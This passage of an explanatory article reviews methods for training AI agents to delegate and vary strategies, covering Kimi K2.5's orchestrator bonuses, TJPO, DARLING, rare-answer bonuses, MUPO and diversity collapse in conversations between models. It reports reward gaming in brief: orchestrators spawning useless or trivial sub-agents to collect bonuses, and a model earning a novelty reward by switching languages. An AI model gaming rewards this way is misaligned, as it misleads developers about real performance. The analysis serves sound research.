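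A direct test would keep the nine agents and the forum, give no directions, and credit each agent only for raising the team's best score. If the best PGR so far were 0.60, a copy would earn nothing and a method that reached 0.62 would earn 0.02. But a small adjustment to the leading method could also earn 0.02, and would often be easier to find than a new approach. To favour new approaches, the rule would have to give less credit to methods from families the team had already used. Describing this rule in the prompt would show how Claude responds to a stated incentive, but the agents would have to be trained on that reward to show whether they learn different strategies from it.

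## Kimi K2.5: rewarding an agent for dividing its work

Anthropic relied on instructions to keep its agents' approaches different. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a reward when training its open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to encourage the model to split tasks among several helper agents. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that the model could otherwise settle into doing everything itself. Moonshot withdrew the reward gradually during training.

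### An orchestrator and its frozen sub-agents

The Agent Swarm system has a main agent, called the orchestrator, that can search the web, browse and run code. The orchestrator also has one tool that creates a sub-agent with a name and a written description of its role, and another that gives a sub-agent a task. It can start many sub-agents at once, or none. Each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and sends back a single message when it finishes.

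Moonshot's method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on frozen copies of the model saved partway through training, so the orchestrator has to read and judge their answers as it would a web page.

The company froze the sub-agents partly because the final reward doesn't show which agent caused a failure. Suppose five sub-agents each look up one fact, and the final answer is wrong because one of them made a mistake or the orchestrator gave it an unclear task. If all five learnt from the final reward, the four that did their jobs well would become less likely to repeat what they did. A correct final answer could also reinforce a sub-agent's mistake that happened not to matter. The orchestrator would also have to learn how to use sub-agents that kept changing.

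Other methods divide credit more fairly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, includes one based on Shapley values, which credit each member of a team with its average contribution across all the orders in which the members could have joined. Calculating these values exactly for five sub-agents would require knowing how well each of 32 possible teams would do, so freezing takes much less computation.

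### Serial collapse

Moonshot calls it serial collapse when an orchestrator that could use sub-agents defaults to working alone. It attributes this to sparse, late and unstable feedback. According to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), an orchestrator often receives a sub-agent's response only after dozens of steps, and the reward for the whole task comes after several sub-agents have started and finished.

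Suppose the orchestrator solves 40% of tasks alone but only 25% with sub-agents, because it is still bad at delegating. Practice could raise the 25% to 60%. Like GRPO, Moonshot's training compares each attempt's reward with the average of a group. If the orchestrator delegates in one attempt out of ten, the average reward is 0.385. Delegated attempts then average 0.135 below that, and solo attempts 0.015 above it, so training makes delegation rarer before the orchestrator has practiced enough to benefit from it. AlphaStar's developers described the same problem in StarCraft.

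Late feedback makes this worse, because one reward has to cover every decision in a long attempt. If a task needs three sub-agents and each succeeds 70% of the time, all three succeed only 34% of the time. A sensible division of the work would then go unrewarded in about two-thirds of attempts.

### Two temporary bonuses

Moonshot's remedy is to add two bonuses to the reward:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

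The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents that work in parallel, the second depends on the share of sub-agents that complete their tasks, and the third scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the first two terms, which are bonuses. The report doesn't give the weights' values or the formulas for the bonuses, so the figures in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that each bonus is worth at most 0.2 and that 90% of sub-agents with real work complete it.

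| What the orchestrator does | Task success | Creation bonus | Completion bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Delegates real work | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Works alone, but creates sub-agents that never finish | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Works alone, but gives sub-agents trivial tasks | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With the creation bonus alone, delegating real work would earn 0.45, more than working alone. But an orchestrator that created useless sub-agents and then did the work itself would earn 0.60. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and added the completion bonus to prevent it. In the example, the completion bonus makes real delegation earn more than creating sub-agents that never finish.

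The last row shows a gap in this defence. A sub-agent whose only task is to look up today's date will complete it every time. Moonshot does not discuss this case, and its seriousness depends on how the training system checks whether a subtask is complete.

Both weights fall to zero over the course of training, which eventually removes the extra reward for sub-agents, whether or not they are useful. If practice has raised the success rate with sub-agents to 60% by then, delegation is the better choice even without a bonus. If the rate has reached only 35%, training will push the orchestrator back towards working alone. A lasting bonus would prevent that, but it would also encourage the orchestrator to delegate tasks that it does better alone.

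### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

The bonuses were not the only incentive to delegate. Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could take, using a measure it calls critical steps. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents, and the count is

critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t ),

where S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by sub-agent i. Only the slowest sub-agent in each group counts.

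Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to search and another to start three sub-agents, which take 5, 8 and 6 steps. The attempt has 2 + 8 = 10 critical steps, while a single agent doing the same work in sequence would need 2 + 5 + 8 + 6 = 21 steps. Moving one step from the slowest sub-agent to the fastest would reduce the number of critical steps to 9. Dividing the work into 17, 1 and 1 steps would raise it to 19, only two fewer than the single agent needs.

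If the limit were 15 critical steps, a single agent could not finish this task, but the three sub-agents could. Delegation would then improve task success itself, even after the bonuses ended. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, describes the measure as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical. The company also chose training tasks that favoured parallel work, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files, but the tasks did not include an instruction to do so.

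Critical steps measure time rather than total work. Ten sub-agents that each take 8 steps in parallel do 80 steps of work but add only 8 to the count.

### Scores and speed

Moonshot measured all the results itself. On WideSearch, where agents collect many items of information from different sources, K2.5 scored 79.0 with sub-agents and 72.7 alone. On the company's internal benchmark, it scored 58.3 with sub-agents and 41.6 alone, but Moonshot designed those tasks to favor parallel work.

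BrowseComp tests difficult web research. The table gives scores for K2.5 and two later models. For the scores in the middle column, the system shortened the agent's history when it grew too long.

| Model | One agent, full history | One agent, shortened history | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| K2.6 | – | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| K3 | 90.4 | 91.2 | – |

K2.5's score rose by 17.8 points with sub-agents, but deleting old history alone raised it by 14.3. An agent working alone fails if its history outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once, while each sub-agent starts with an empty history. Most of the swarm's advantage on this test may therefore come from having more room for history. The swarm could also do more work, since the orchestrator was allowed 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100.

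The gain in speed is less surprising but probably more useful. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the speedup was larger for higher target scores.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the model that followed in April 2026 can run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, compared with 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. Moonshot did not say whether it had changed the training reward. The newer model's swarm outscored a single agent with shortened history by 3.1 points, about the same margin as K2.5's.

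The much larger K3 came out in July and can read a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, about four times as many as K2.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 90.4 with the full history, higher than the score of K2.6's swarm. It gives no separate swarm score, but one of its demonstrations used more than 20 sub-agents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. A stronger model that can read more at once may not need sub-agents for accuracy on tests like BrowseComp, but they can still save time.

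### Whether delegation outlasts its bonus

Parallel work and accuracy both increased during training, even as the bonuses shrank. This suggests that delegation had begun to raise the agent's reward without them. The evidence is inconclusive because Moonshot does not report when the bonuses reached zero or how long training continued afterwards.

The company also reports no comparison with a model trained without the bonuses. It tested one trained model with and without sub-agents, so the benchmark scores measure the effect of using sub-agents during a task but not the effect of the bonuses on training. The limit on critical steps alone could have preserved delegation. In the tests, the tool's instructions also encouraged the orchestrator to launch several agents at once whenever possible.

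A better experiment would train orchestrators with and without the temporary bonuses, under a limit on either critical steps or total steps, and continue training for some time after the bonuses ended. If only the orchestrators that had received bonuses kept delegating under the total-step limit, the bonuses had helped them find a strategy they would otherwise have missed.

Training an orchestrator to keep delegating also does not necessarily preserve several strategies, because one that always delegates has no more variety in this choice than one that always works alone. Moonshot says that its orchestrator learns when to work in parallel, but does not report how often K2.5 chooses to work alone on simple tasks.

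### Dividing work without varying the method

Sub-agents can divide a task without approaching it in different ways. In one of Moonshot's examples, sub-agents analysed 24 hours of video from a computer game. Each used much the same method on a different segment, extracting frames and looking for important events. This division produces what Amir and colleagues call a heterogeneity gain, because agents that all watched the same segment would have missed the rest.

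Other orchestrators divide work this way without special training. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), agents translated a mathematical theory into proofs that a computer could check. The orchestrator sent three to five sub-agents to separate groups of files without the researchers suggesting it. Working on separate files kept the sub-agents from making conflicting edits, even if they used the same proof techniques.

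Parallel work can also include different attempts at the same problem. The orchestrator in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) can compare answers from independent lines of reasoning, so that one mistaken line does not ruin the result. Moonshot's step limit allows this, because a second sub-agent trying another method adds to the count only if it is the slowest. But the limit does not reward trying a second method, and the creation bonus, as Moonshot describes it, rewards starting sub-agents regardless of how much their methods differ.

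K2.5's orchestrator gives its sub-agents different roles, such as physics researcher and fact checker. But a role is only a description, and PopGen's programs often did not play as described. Researchers could test whether K2.5's sub-agents use different strategies by giving the same question to sub-agents with different roles and classifying their methods. K2.6 can also coordinate agents that run on other companies' models. This might add more variety than new role descriptions, but Moonshot has not measured it.

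### Two agents that cannot swap roles

K2.5's sub-agents cannot develop separate skills through PARL because their weights never change. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained all members of small teams together. One task was to find a route across a 10×10 grid. A tool agent wrote code to calculate it, and a planner checked the result and chose the moves.

Ordinary GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt. In a conversation between agents, later prompts contain what the agents wrote earlier, so the prompts in separate conversations soon differ and the replies can't be compared. AT-GRPO instead samples four replies from one agent at a given turn, compares them, and continues the conversation from the best one. Each agent's reward combines the team's result with a score for its own job.

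The table gives the results on the grid task for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5% |
| Two untrained agents | 10% |
| Two agents trained separately, then paired | 16% |
| Two agents trained together | 96% |
| The same two agents with their roles exchanged | 6% |

Training together had made the two models different, since neither could replace the other. The swap does not show why they failed. A model in the wrong role might choose bad moves, or the only problem might be that it writes its answer in a format the other agent cannot use. Replacing one agent at a time would help separate these explanations.

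The team also did not need two sets of weights. In the main comparison, one model trained to play both roles scored 96%, and separate models scored 97%. A single policy can therefore keep two strategies if the prompt specifies which one to use. Separate models did better by 1 to 3 points on programming, where writing code and writing tests are quite different jobs. On OlympiadBench, the shared model scored 39.6% and the separate models 35.2%. The mathematics team paired an agent that used tools with one that reasoned directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tool agent benefits from the reasoner's training data because it often has to reason to use its tools.

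This is variety across a team, but each member may still have only one way of doing its job. The tool agent learnt to write standard route-finding algorithms, but the researchers did not count how often it used each one. They also chose the roles, so the agents did not have to discover that dividing the work was useful.

The experiments lend some support to Moonshot's worry about unstable training. When Zhao and colleagues trained a larger pair with ordinary GRPO, its score on a set of programming problems fell from 17.6% to 10.3%, whereas AT-GRPO raised it to 18.1%. Training a whole team can work, at least with two agents and fixed roles. It would be harder with K2.5's sub-agents, because the orchestrator invents their roles for each task, so a separate model would have no stable role to specialise in.

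## Household tasks: a direct reward for varied solutions

Moonshot's bonus rewarded an orchestrator for starting sub-agents, whether or not they worked in different ways. A more direct approach is to measure how differently an agent solves the same task on repeated attempts and reward the difference. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO). The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

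The household tasks come from ALFWorld, where an agent reads a text description of its surroundings and types commands. It might have to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, or clean a ladle and put it on the dining table. The agent has 50 steps to finish the task and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds.

### Turning a route into numbers

TJPO requires a developer to decide which differences matter and write a descriptor, a rule that turns a whole trajectory into a list of numbers. Fu and colleagues used two descriptors for ALFWorld. The location descriptor gives the share of the agent's moves to each place, and the action descriptor gives the share of its actions in each of 15 types, such as opening or cleaning.

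An agent that walks to the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet has a location descriptor with 1/3 for each of these places and 0 for all others. If it goes to the toilet instead of the dresser on another attempt, two of the numbers change by 1/3. The distance between the two descriptors is √(1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.47.

Pairwise diversity is the average distance over all pairs of attempts,

D_pair = 2/(G(G − 1)) · Σ d(zᵢ, zⱼ),

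where G is the number of attempts, zᵢ is the descriptor of attempt i, and the sum runs over every pair. If seven of eight attempts take the dresser route and one takes the toilet route, 7 of the 28 pairs are 0.47 apart and the others are identical, so the diversity is 0.118.

This measure can favour extremes over variety. Suppose the descriptor is a single number. Four attempts at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have an average distance of 0.67, while four at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have an average of 0.56, although the second group contains four strategies and the first only two. Determinantal diversity corrects this. It starts from a table K of similarities between attempts,

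Kᵢⱼ = exp( −‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 10 ),

and calculates

D_det = log det(K + ηI),

where I is the identity matrix and η is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant measures the volume that the rows of the table span. For two attempts with similarity k, it is 1 − k² if we ignore η, which is zero when the attempts are identical. A duplicate in a larger group also brings the determinant close to zero, however far apart the other attempts are.

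### Why a bonus for the whole group disappears

Both formulas give one score to a group of attempts. The obvious way to use that score is to add it to the reward of every attempt in the group. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which now includes the bonus:

(rᵢ + λD) − mean(r + λD) = rᵢ − mean(r),

where λ is the weight of the bonus. If three of four attempts succeed and the bonus is 0.5, the rewards rise from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The average rises from 0.75 to 1.25, so each attempt is as far from the average as before and the bonus has no effect. Comparing several groups with each other, as one of the pass@k methods does, would avoid this problem.

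Fu and colleagues instead give each attempt credit for its own contribution. With pairwise diversity, the credit is the attempt's average distance from the others:

cᵢ = 1/(G − 1) · Σ d(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i.

With determinantal diversity, it is the determinant for the whole group divided by the determinant without attempt i. TJPO then standardises the credits, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and adds them to the task advantage with weight λ:

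new advantage = Aᵢ + λ · ĉᵢ.

Suppose four attempts have descriptors 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each of the three identical attempts is an average distance of 1/3 from the other three attempts, and the odd one is an average distance of 1. The standardised credits are −0.58 for each identical attempt and +1.73 for the odd one. If all four succeed, the task advantages are zero and the credits alone determine the update. Training then makes the rarer strategy more likely, which counteracts the tendency of repeated sampling to favour the common one.

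If only the odd attempt fails, its task advantage is −1.73. With λ = 0.3, its total is −1.73 + 0.52 = −1.21, so training still discourages it. With λ = 1, the credit exactly cancels the task advantages of all four attempts, so the model learns nothing from the group. If all four attempts fail, any positive λ makes the odd failure more likely, because every task advantage is zero.

Standardising also means that the size of a difference hardly matters. Descriptors of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 would produce the same credits as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so an agent whose other attempts are identical can get as much credit for a trivial variation as for a new approach.

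### More routes to the same cabinet

For ALFWorld, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They added the credit to GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. Each trained model made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks. The diversity scores in the table compare pairs of successful attempts. The two penalties for repeated words apply when the model generates text, not during training.

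| Method | Success | Action diversity | Location diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.0495 | 0.0858 |
| GiGPO, presence penalty | 90.8% | 0.0458 | 0.0895 |
| GiGPO, repetition penalty | 92.3% | 0.0494 | 0.0873 |
| TJPO, action descriptor | 86.8% | 0.0780 | 0.1002 |
| TJPO, location descriptor | 90.5% | 0.0601 | 0.1316 |

The location descriptor raised location diversity by 53% and lowered success by about one point, a drop that could easily be chance with 128 tasks. The action descriptor lowered success by almost five points. With determinantal diversity, the pattern reversed. The action version matched GiGPO's 91.6% success rate, while the location version fell to 87.8%. Fu and colleagues trained each version only once, so it is hard to tell how much of any drop in success is due to the descriptor rather than chance. Penalising repeated words barely changed the routes, as one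 would expect if wording and strategy vary separately.

The extra diversity was in the agents' routes to the spray bottle. GiGPO's agent took the dresser route in seven of eight attempts. TJPO's agent went straight to the toilet, where there was also a bottle, in three attempts. In four it checked the countertop before going to the toilet, and in one it took the dresser route. The effective number of routes, calculated from their entropy, rose from 1.5 to 2.6. All 16 attempts succeeded, and the three direct ones were a step shorter than GiGPO's, so the agent was not earning reward by wandering.

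This task was unusually varied. Across all tasks, the average location diversity with TJPO was 0.13, about what you would get if one attempt in eight took a different route. Some tasks may have only one sensible route, which would keep the average low.

Raising the weight λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased location diversity from 0.094 to 0.132, but raising it further to 0.5 increased diversity only to 0.136. Success fell from 92.1% to 90.5% and then to 90.0%. Successful attempts were not longer on average at λ = 0.5 than without the credit.

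For Sokoban, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which sees the board as an image. Training with a descriptor based on pairs of consecutive moves raised diversity, as measured by that descriptor, from 0.015 to 0.068, with a success rate of 84.3%. Training with one based on the squares visited raised diversity on its own measure from 0.009 to 0.052, with a success rate of 80.6%. The second descriptor reconstructs the agent's path from its commands. As described, it keeps the path on a 7×7 grid but ignores walls, so an agent that pushed against a wall might appear to have found a new route.

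### When the usual place is off limits

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful. They picked 15 ALFWorld tasks in which the agent could get a suitable object from either of two kinds of place, such as a countertop or a dining table. In one test, they instructed the agent to avoid one kind of place and counted an attempt as successful only if the agent complied. In the other, one kind of place was unavailable, and the agent found out only when it tried to go there. Each test consisted of 240 attempts, half with each kind of place off limits.

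| | GiGPO | TJPO, location descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Told to avoid a place | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Place unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

TJPO's agent, trained here with λ = 0.5, did 8.3 points better when the user ruled out a place and 7.5 points better when a place was unavailable. It seems to have been better at switching to the other place, perhaps because it had practised both routes. Random variety would not explain the gains, because an agent that ignored the restriction and went to only one place per attempt would succeed half the time on average, however it divided its attempts between the two.

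However, the test was small: the gain of 8.3 points amounts to 20 of 240 attempts, and three of the 30 combinations of task and restriction could account for all of it. The tasks also had a known alternative by design, so the benefit on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

Both models were small, so it is also unclear whether the results carry over to more capable ones, or to tasks where nobody knows in advance which differences matter. The location descriptor ignores the order of visits, so searching the dresser before the countertop looks the same as searching the countertop first. A developer who wanted an agent to vary how it repairs software would have to choose what the descriptor counts, such as files edited or tests run, and the agent would vary that.

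### Multiplying quality by variety

A trained classifier can replace the hand-written descriptor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used one to judge whether two answers have the same meaning. Their method, DARLING, sets

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each use a different idea. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so it earns 2/3 of its quality score. The other two jokes earn their full scores. In mathematics, where quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer earns nothing, even if it is unusual.

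A correct answer can lose probability under this rule. If seven attempts solve a problem in one way and the eighth in another, their rewards are 1/7 and 1. The average is 1/4, so the common solution has an advantage of −0.11 and the rare one +0.75. (DARLING subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.)

DARLING improved both the quality and variety of answers to open-ended requests. In the table, the win rate is against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column is the average number of distinct answers per request on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

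| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

On four sets of competition problems, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 26.9% on one attempt after training with DARLING and 23.4% after training with GRPO. With 128 attempts, the figures were 61.0% and 53.4%. Unlike pass@k training, DARLING did not reduce accuracy on single attempts.

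Multiplying quality by variety does not seem to be essential. Putting them on the same scale and adding them gave the smaller Llama model a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation mattered more, because DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers with it. Li and colleagues explain that dividing magnifies small, noisy differences between quality scores. TJPO also divides its diversity credits by their standard deviation, so it could be worth testing without that step.

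The gains in variety are partly a product of how the researchers measured them. The reward's classifier learnt from the same dataset of human judgments as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier, and it agreed with people on only 78% of held-out pairs. For mathematics, another language model supplied the labels. The researchers told it to count two solutions as different even if they shared a general approach but differed in an important intermediate step, which is a looser standard than requiring different strategies.

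Rewarding unusual sequences of words, a cruder measure of variety, worked less well. Accuracy on single attempts at mathematics fell below GRPO's, and the model sometimes earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

### Bonuses for rare answers

In mathematics, it is simpler to compare final answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, noticed that during GRPO models gave fewer different answers even to questions they had never solved. Plain GRPO gets no signal from such questions, so the researchers concluded that the loss had spread from solved questions. Their first remedy adds a bonus for rare answers,

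b = min(1, 1/√N),

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question during training. An answer that has come up four times earns 0.5, and one that has come up 100 times earns 0.1.

With this bonus, models solved more of the training questions but did not consistently do better on new ones. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. If the constant is 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty once an answer has come up more than four times. Song and colleagues switch the bonus off when every attempt in a group is correct, since it would otherwise penalize correct answers.

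Another version looks only at the current group of n attempts and penalises repetition:

b = −(number of other attempts with the same answer) / n.

If three of eight attempts answer 42, each of them loses 2/8, or 0.25, before weighting.

An agent could satisfy either rule without much variety. It could earn the historical bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group, or avoid the repetition penalty by giving the same set of eight different wrong answers on every pass. In practice, both methods generally beat GRPO on test questions. The historical bonus with a constant gave the best results in most settings, while the repetition penalty left more variety at the end of training.

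Neither rule checks whether an answer is correct. All correct answers to one of these questions are equivalent, so once a model has found the right answer, any different answer must be wrong. Consistent with this, the repetition penalty produced more variety than GRPO only on questions that the model had not solved, where eight attempts contained 5.39 different answers with the penalty and 4.81 with GRPO. On solved questions, both figures were 2.28. Rewarding rare answers can help a model keep searching, but it cannot preserve a second correct method. It would also help little in ALFWorld, where the only outcomes are success and failure.

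### Comparing attempts that reason alike

In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning of models that answer questions about images became much less diverse within the first 20 steps of GRPO training. Their alternative, Multi-Group Policy Optimization (MUPO), samples 15 answers, sorts them into three clusters by the meaning of their reasoning, and calculates each answer's advantage within its cluster.

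Suppose six of nine answers using approach A are correct, and two of six answers using approach B are correct. B's success rate of 33% is below the overall rate of 53%, so GRPO makes B less likely relative to A. MUPO compares B's answers only with each other. The correct ones become more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but B as a whole does not lose probability to A.

MUPO also rewards answers for being far from the other clusters:

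reward = accuracy + format + λ · [1 if correct, otherwise 0] · distance,

where distance is the average difference in meaning between the answer's reasoning and the reasoning in the other clusters. The weight λ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 during training, so the model gradually concentrates more on accuracy.

The clearest evidence comes from varying the number of clusters. With one cluster, which makes the method equivalent to GRPO, average accuracy on five tests was 51.9%. It rose to 55.4% with three clusters and was 55.0% with five. In a longer run on six mathematics tests, a MUPO model with 7 billion parameters solved 51.6% of problems with one attempt and 58.8% with four. The untrained model solved 40.1% and 56.5%, and the best earlier model in Tian and colleagues' comparison solved 49.1% and 52.8%. That earlier model was trained on different data, so the comparison between numbers of clusters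 is fairer.

In one example of a new strategy, the MUPO model estimated the height of a building in a photograph by comparing it with a nearby telegraph pole. An earlier model had added up the heights of the floors and got the wrong answer. But MUPO always makes three clusters of at least three answers, even when all the answers use the same strategy. The clusters would then reflect smaller differences, and the reward would increase those differences.

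### Whether failed attempts count

An agent can look diverse by failing in many different ways. Fu and colleagues avoid this in their reported scores by counting diversity only among successful attempts. But during training, TJPO gives credit to failed attempts too, and the other methods vary in how they treat failures.

| Method | What has to differ | Can a failed attempt earn credit? |
|---|---|---|
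| TJPO | Places visited or types of action | Yes |
| DARLING | Meaning, as judged by a classifier | Not in mathematics |
| Outcome-based exploration | Final answer | Yes |
| MUPO | Meaning of the reasoning | No |

MUPO, and DARLING when applied to mathematics, reward only correct answers, but they also measure how far those answers are from wrong ones. As a result, a rare successful strategy can earn less than a common one. Suppose an agent writes eight database queries, of which three joins and one subquery succeed and four other subqueries fail. Under DARLING's formula, each join earns 5/7 because it differs from five of the other seven attempts. The successful subquery earns only 3/7 because it differs from the three joins but not from the four failed subqueries.

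If the formula compared only successful attempts, the subquery would earn 1 and each join would earn 1/3. But a group with fewer than two successes would give no information about variety, so the reward would disappear on the hardest tasks, where the agent most needs to try something new. TJPO's credit still works on those tasks, although it cannot distinguish a promising failure from a pointless one.

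A developer could combine the two rules by rewarding any variety until an agent has solved a task at least twice, and after that only variety among its successes. Comparing TJPO with and without this change would show whether rewarding varied failures helps the agent find new strategies or mostly teaches it to fail in different ways.

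## Conversations among models: a diversity reward that failed

TJPO could reward an agent for failing in an unusual way, but its main reward was still for completing the task. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with no task, rewarding it only for saying something different, and it soon wrote nonsense. This reward was one of thirteen methods they tried for making conversations between models more varied, and none worked reliably.

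### Three models with nothing to discuss

In the basic set-up, three copies of one model talk to each other in rounds. Their instructions contain no topic or goal, only a statement that they exist in an infinite space without rules and can do what they like. Each copy sees the recent conversation and some passages from earlier rounds. The weights stay fixed, so any change in the models' output has to come from the text they see.

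The researchers ran 1,000 rounds three times with each of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4. They split each conversation into intervals of ten rounds and turned the text of interval t into a list of numbers, eₜ, that represents its meaning. Within-run diversity is the distance between an interval and the first interval of the same conversation,

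1 − cos(eₜ, e₁),

where the cosine is 1 for identical meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Cross-run diversity applies the same formula to separate conversations at the same point in time and averages over all pairs.

Despite its name, within-run diversity measures how far a conversation has moved, not how varied it is. If the models switched from music to cooking in round 11 and then repeated one recipe for ever, the score would stay high. The Vendi score, the effective number of different texts, does not have this problem. It starts from a table of similarities between texts, scaled so that the table's eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, and calculates

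exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ ).

Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an effective number of 1.38. Kong and colleagues divide this by the number of texts, so the normalised score is 0.69. It would be 1 if the texts were unrelated.

In the second half of the conversations, the average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.19. This distance grew mostly early on and then levelled off, although the models kept using new words. The normalised Vendi score fell from 0.716 in the first third of a conversation to 0.696 in the last. In a separate analysis that sorted the vocabulary into 20 topics, the effective number of topics per interval fell from 2.4 to 1.6.

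Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, a strong term for a 3% fall in the Vendi score. The conversations seem mostly to have started within a narrow range and stayed there. They also did not all converge, since a classifier trained on shorter conversations could still identify which model had written a round of text with 97% accuracy.

Talking to other agents may not be the cause, because a single model that repeatedly took its own output as input also moved away from its starting point at first and then levelled off.

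### Comparison with people on Reddit

To compare the models with humans, the researchers picked six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They took 20,000 tokens of comments on each question and had groups of three models discuss the same questions at the same length. The table gives averages over the six questions, with four models averaged together.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 0.507 | 0.367 |
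| Normalised Vendi score | 0.562 | 0.249 |

Each Vendi score is calculated from 20 short passages, so the scores correspond to about 11 different passages for people and 5 for models. The human discussions became slightly more varied as they went on, while the models' discussions became slightly less varied.

Each Reddit discussion had many more participants than the model conversations, which took place among three copies of a model. A statistical adjustment for this reduced the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the gap in Vendi score from 0.313 to 0.225. The researchers also ordered the comments by time, which can place replies to different people next to each other and make the text look more varied than a real conversation. Conversations among three people would be a fairer comparison.

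### Thirteen interventions

The interventions covered most of what a developer might try:

- changing the temperature, the length of messages, the prompt, the number of agents or the software that coordinates them;
- removing the long-term memory, choosing more varied memories, or steering word choice away from recent messages;
- mixing models, using models with fewer safety restrictions, or suppressing the tendency to agree;
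- inserting unrelated text, or training for diversity.

Most tests lasted 200 rounds, with three conversations for each model and setting.

Temperature had the most striking effect. Raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and cross-run diversity from 0.45 to 0.02. At temperature 2, the models often wrote disconnected fragments in several languages. Such text probably scored low on diversity because each interval pools ten rounds of text, and two large random samples of words have similar average meanings.

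The researchers warn against concluding that higher temperatures generally reduce diversity. Intermediate temperatures tended to move conversations furthest, and DeepSeek-V3's within-run diversity was about the same at a temperature of 2 as at the standard 0.9.

Groups that combined GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 were no more varied than groups of a single model. Late in the conversation, the mixed groups' diversity averaged 0.249, compared with 0.219 for groups of only DeepSeek-V3 and 0.405 for groups of only Phi-4. Chen, Tong and colleagues did get more varied research proposals from mixed groups in their larger test, so mixing may help more when the agents have to produce something.

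The experiment ran only three conversations per setting, so it could easily have missed modest gains. One prompt told the models to treat their memories as a list of subjects to avoid. It raised within-run diversity in all four models tested, by 0.02 to 0.09. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own, though a test that pooled the models might have detected an effect. But the prompt did not make separate conversations differ more from each other, and cross-run diversity fell slightly in three of the four models.

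Another prompt assigned the models the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper" in a research discussion and told them to keep several ideas under discussion. It lowered both kinds of diversity in every model. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because conversations that all start with AI research will be more alike than conversations that can be about anything.

### A reward for being different

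For the diversity reward, Kong and colleagues trained Qwen-7B, a small open model, while its copies were talking. At each turn the model wrote six candidate messages, and each candidate earned

r = 0.7 · ln(1 − s_recent) + 0.3 · ln(1 − s_start),

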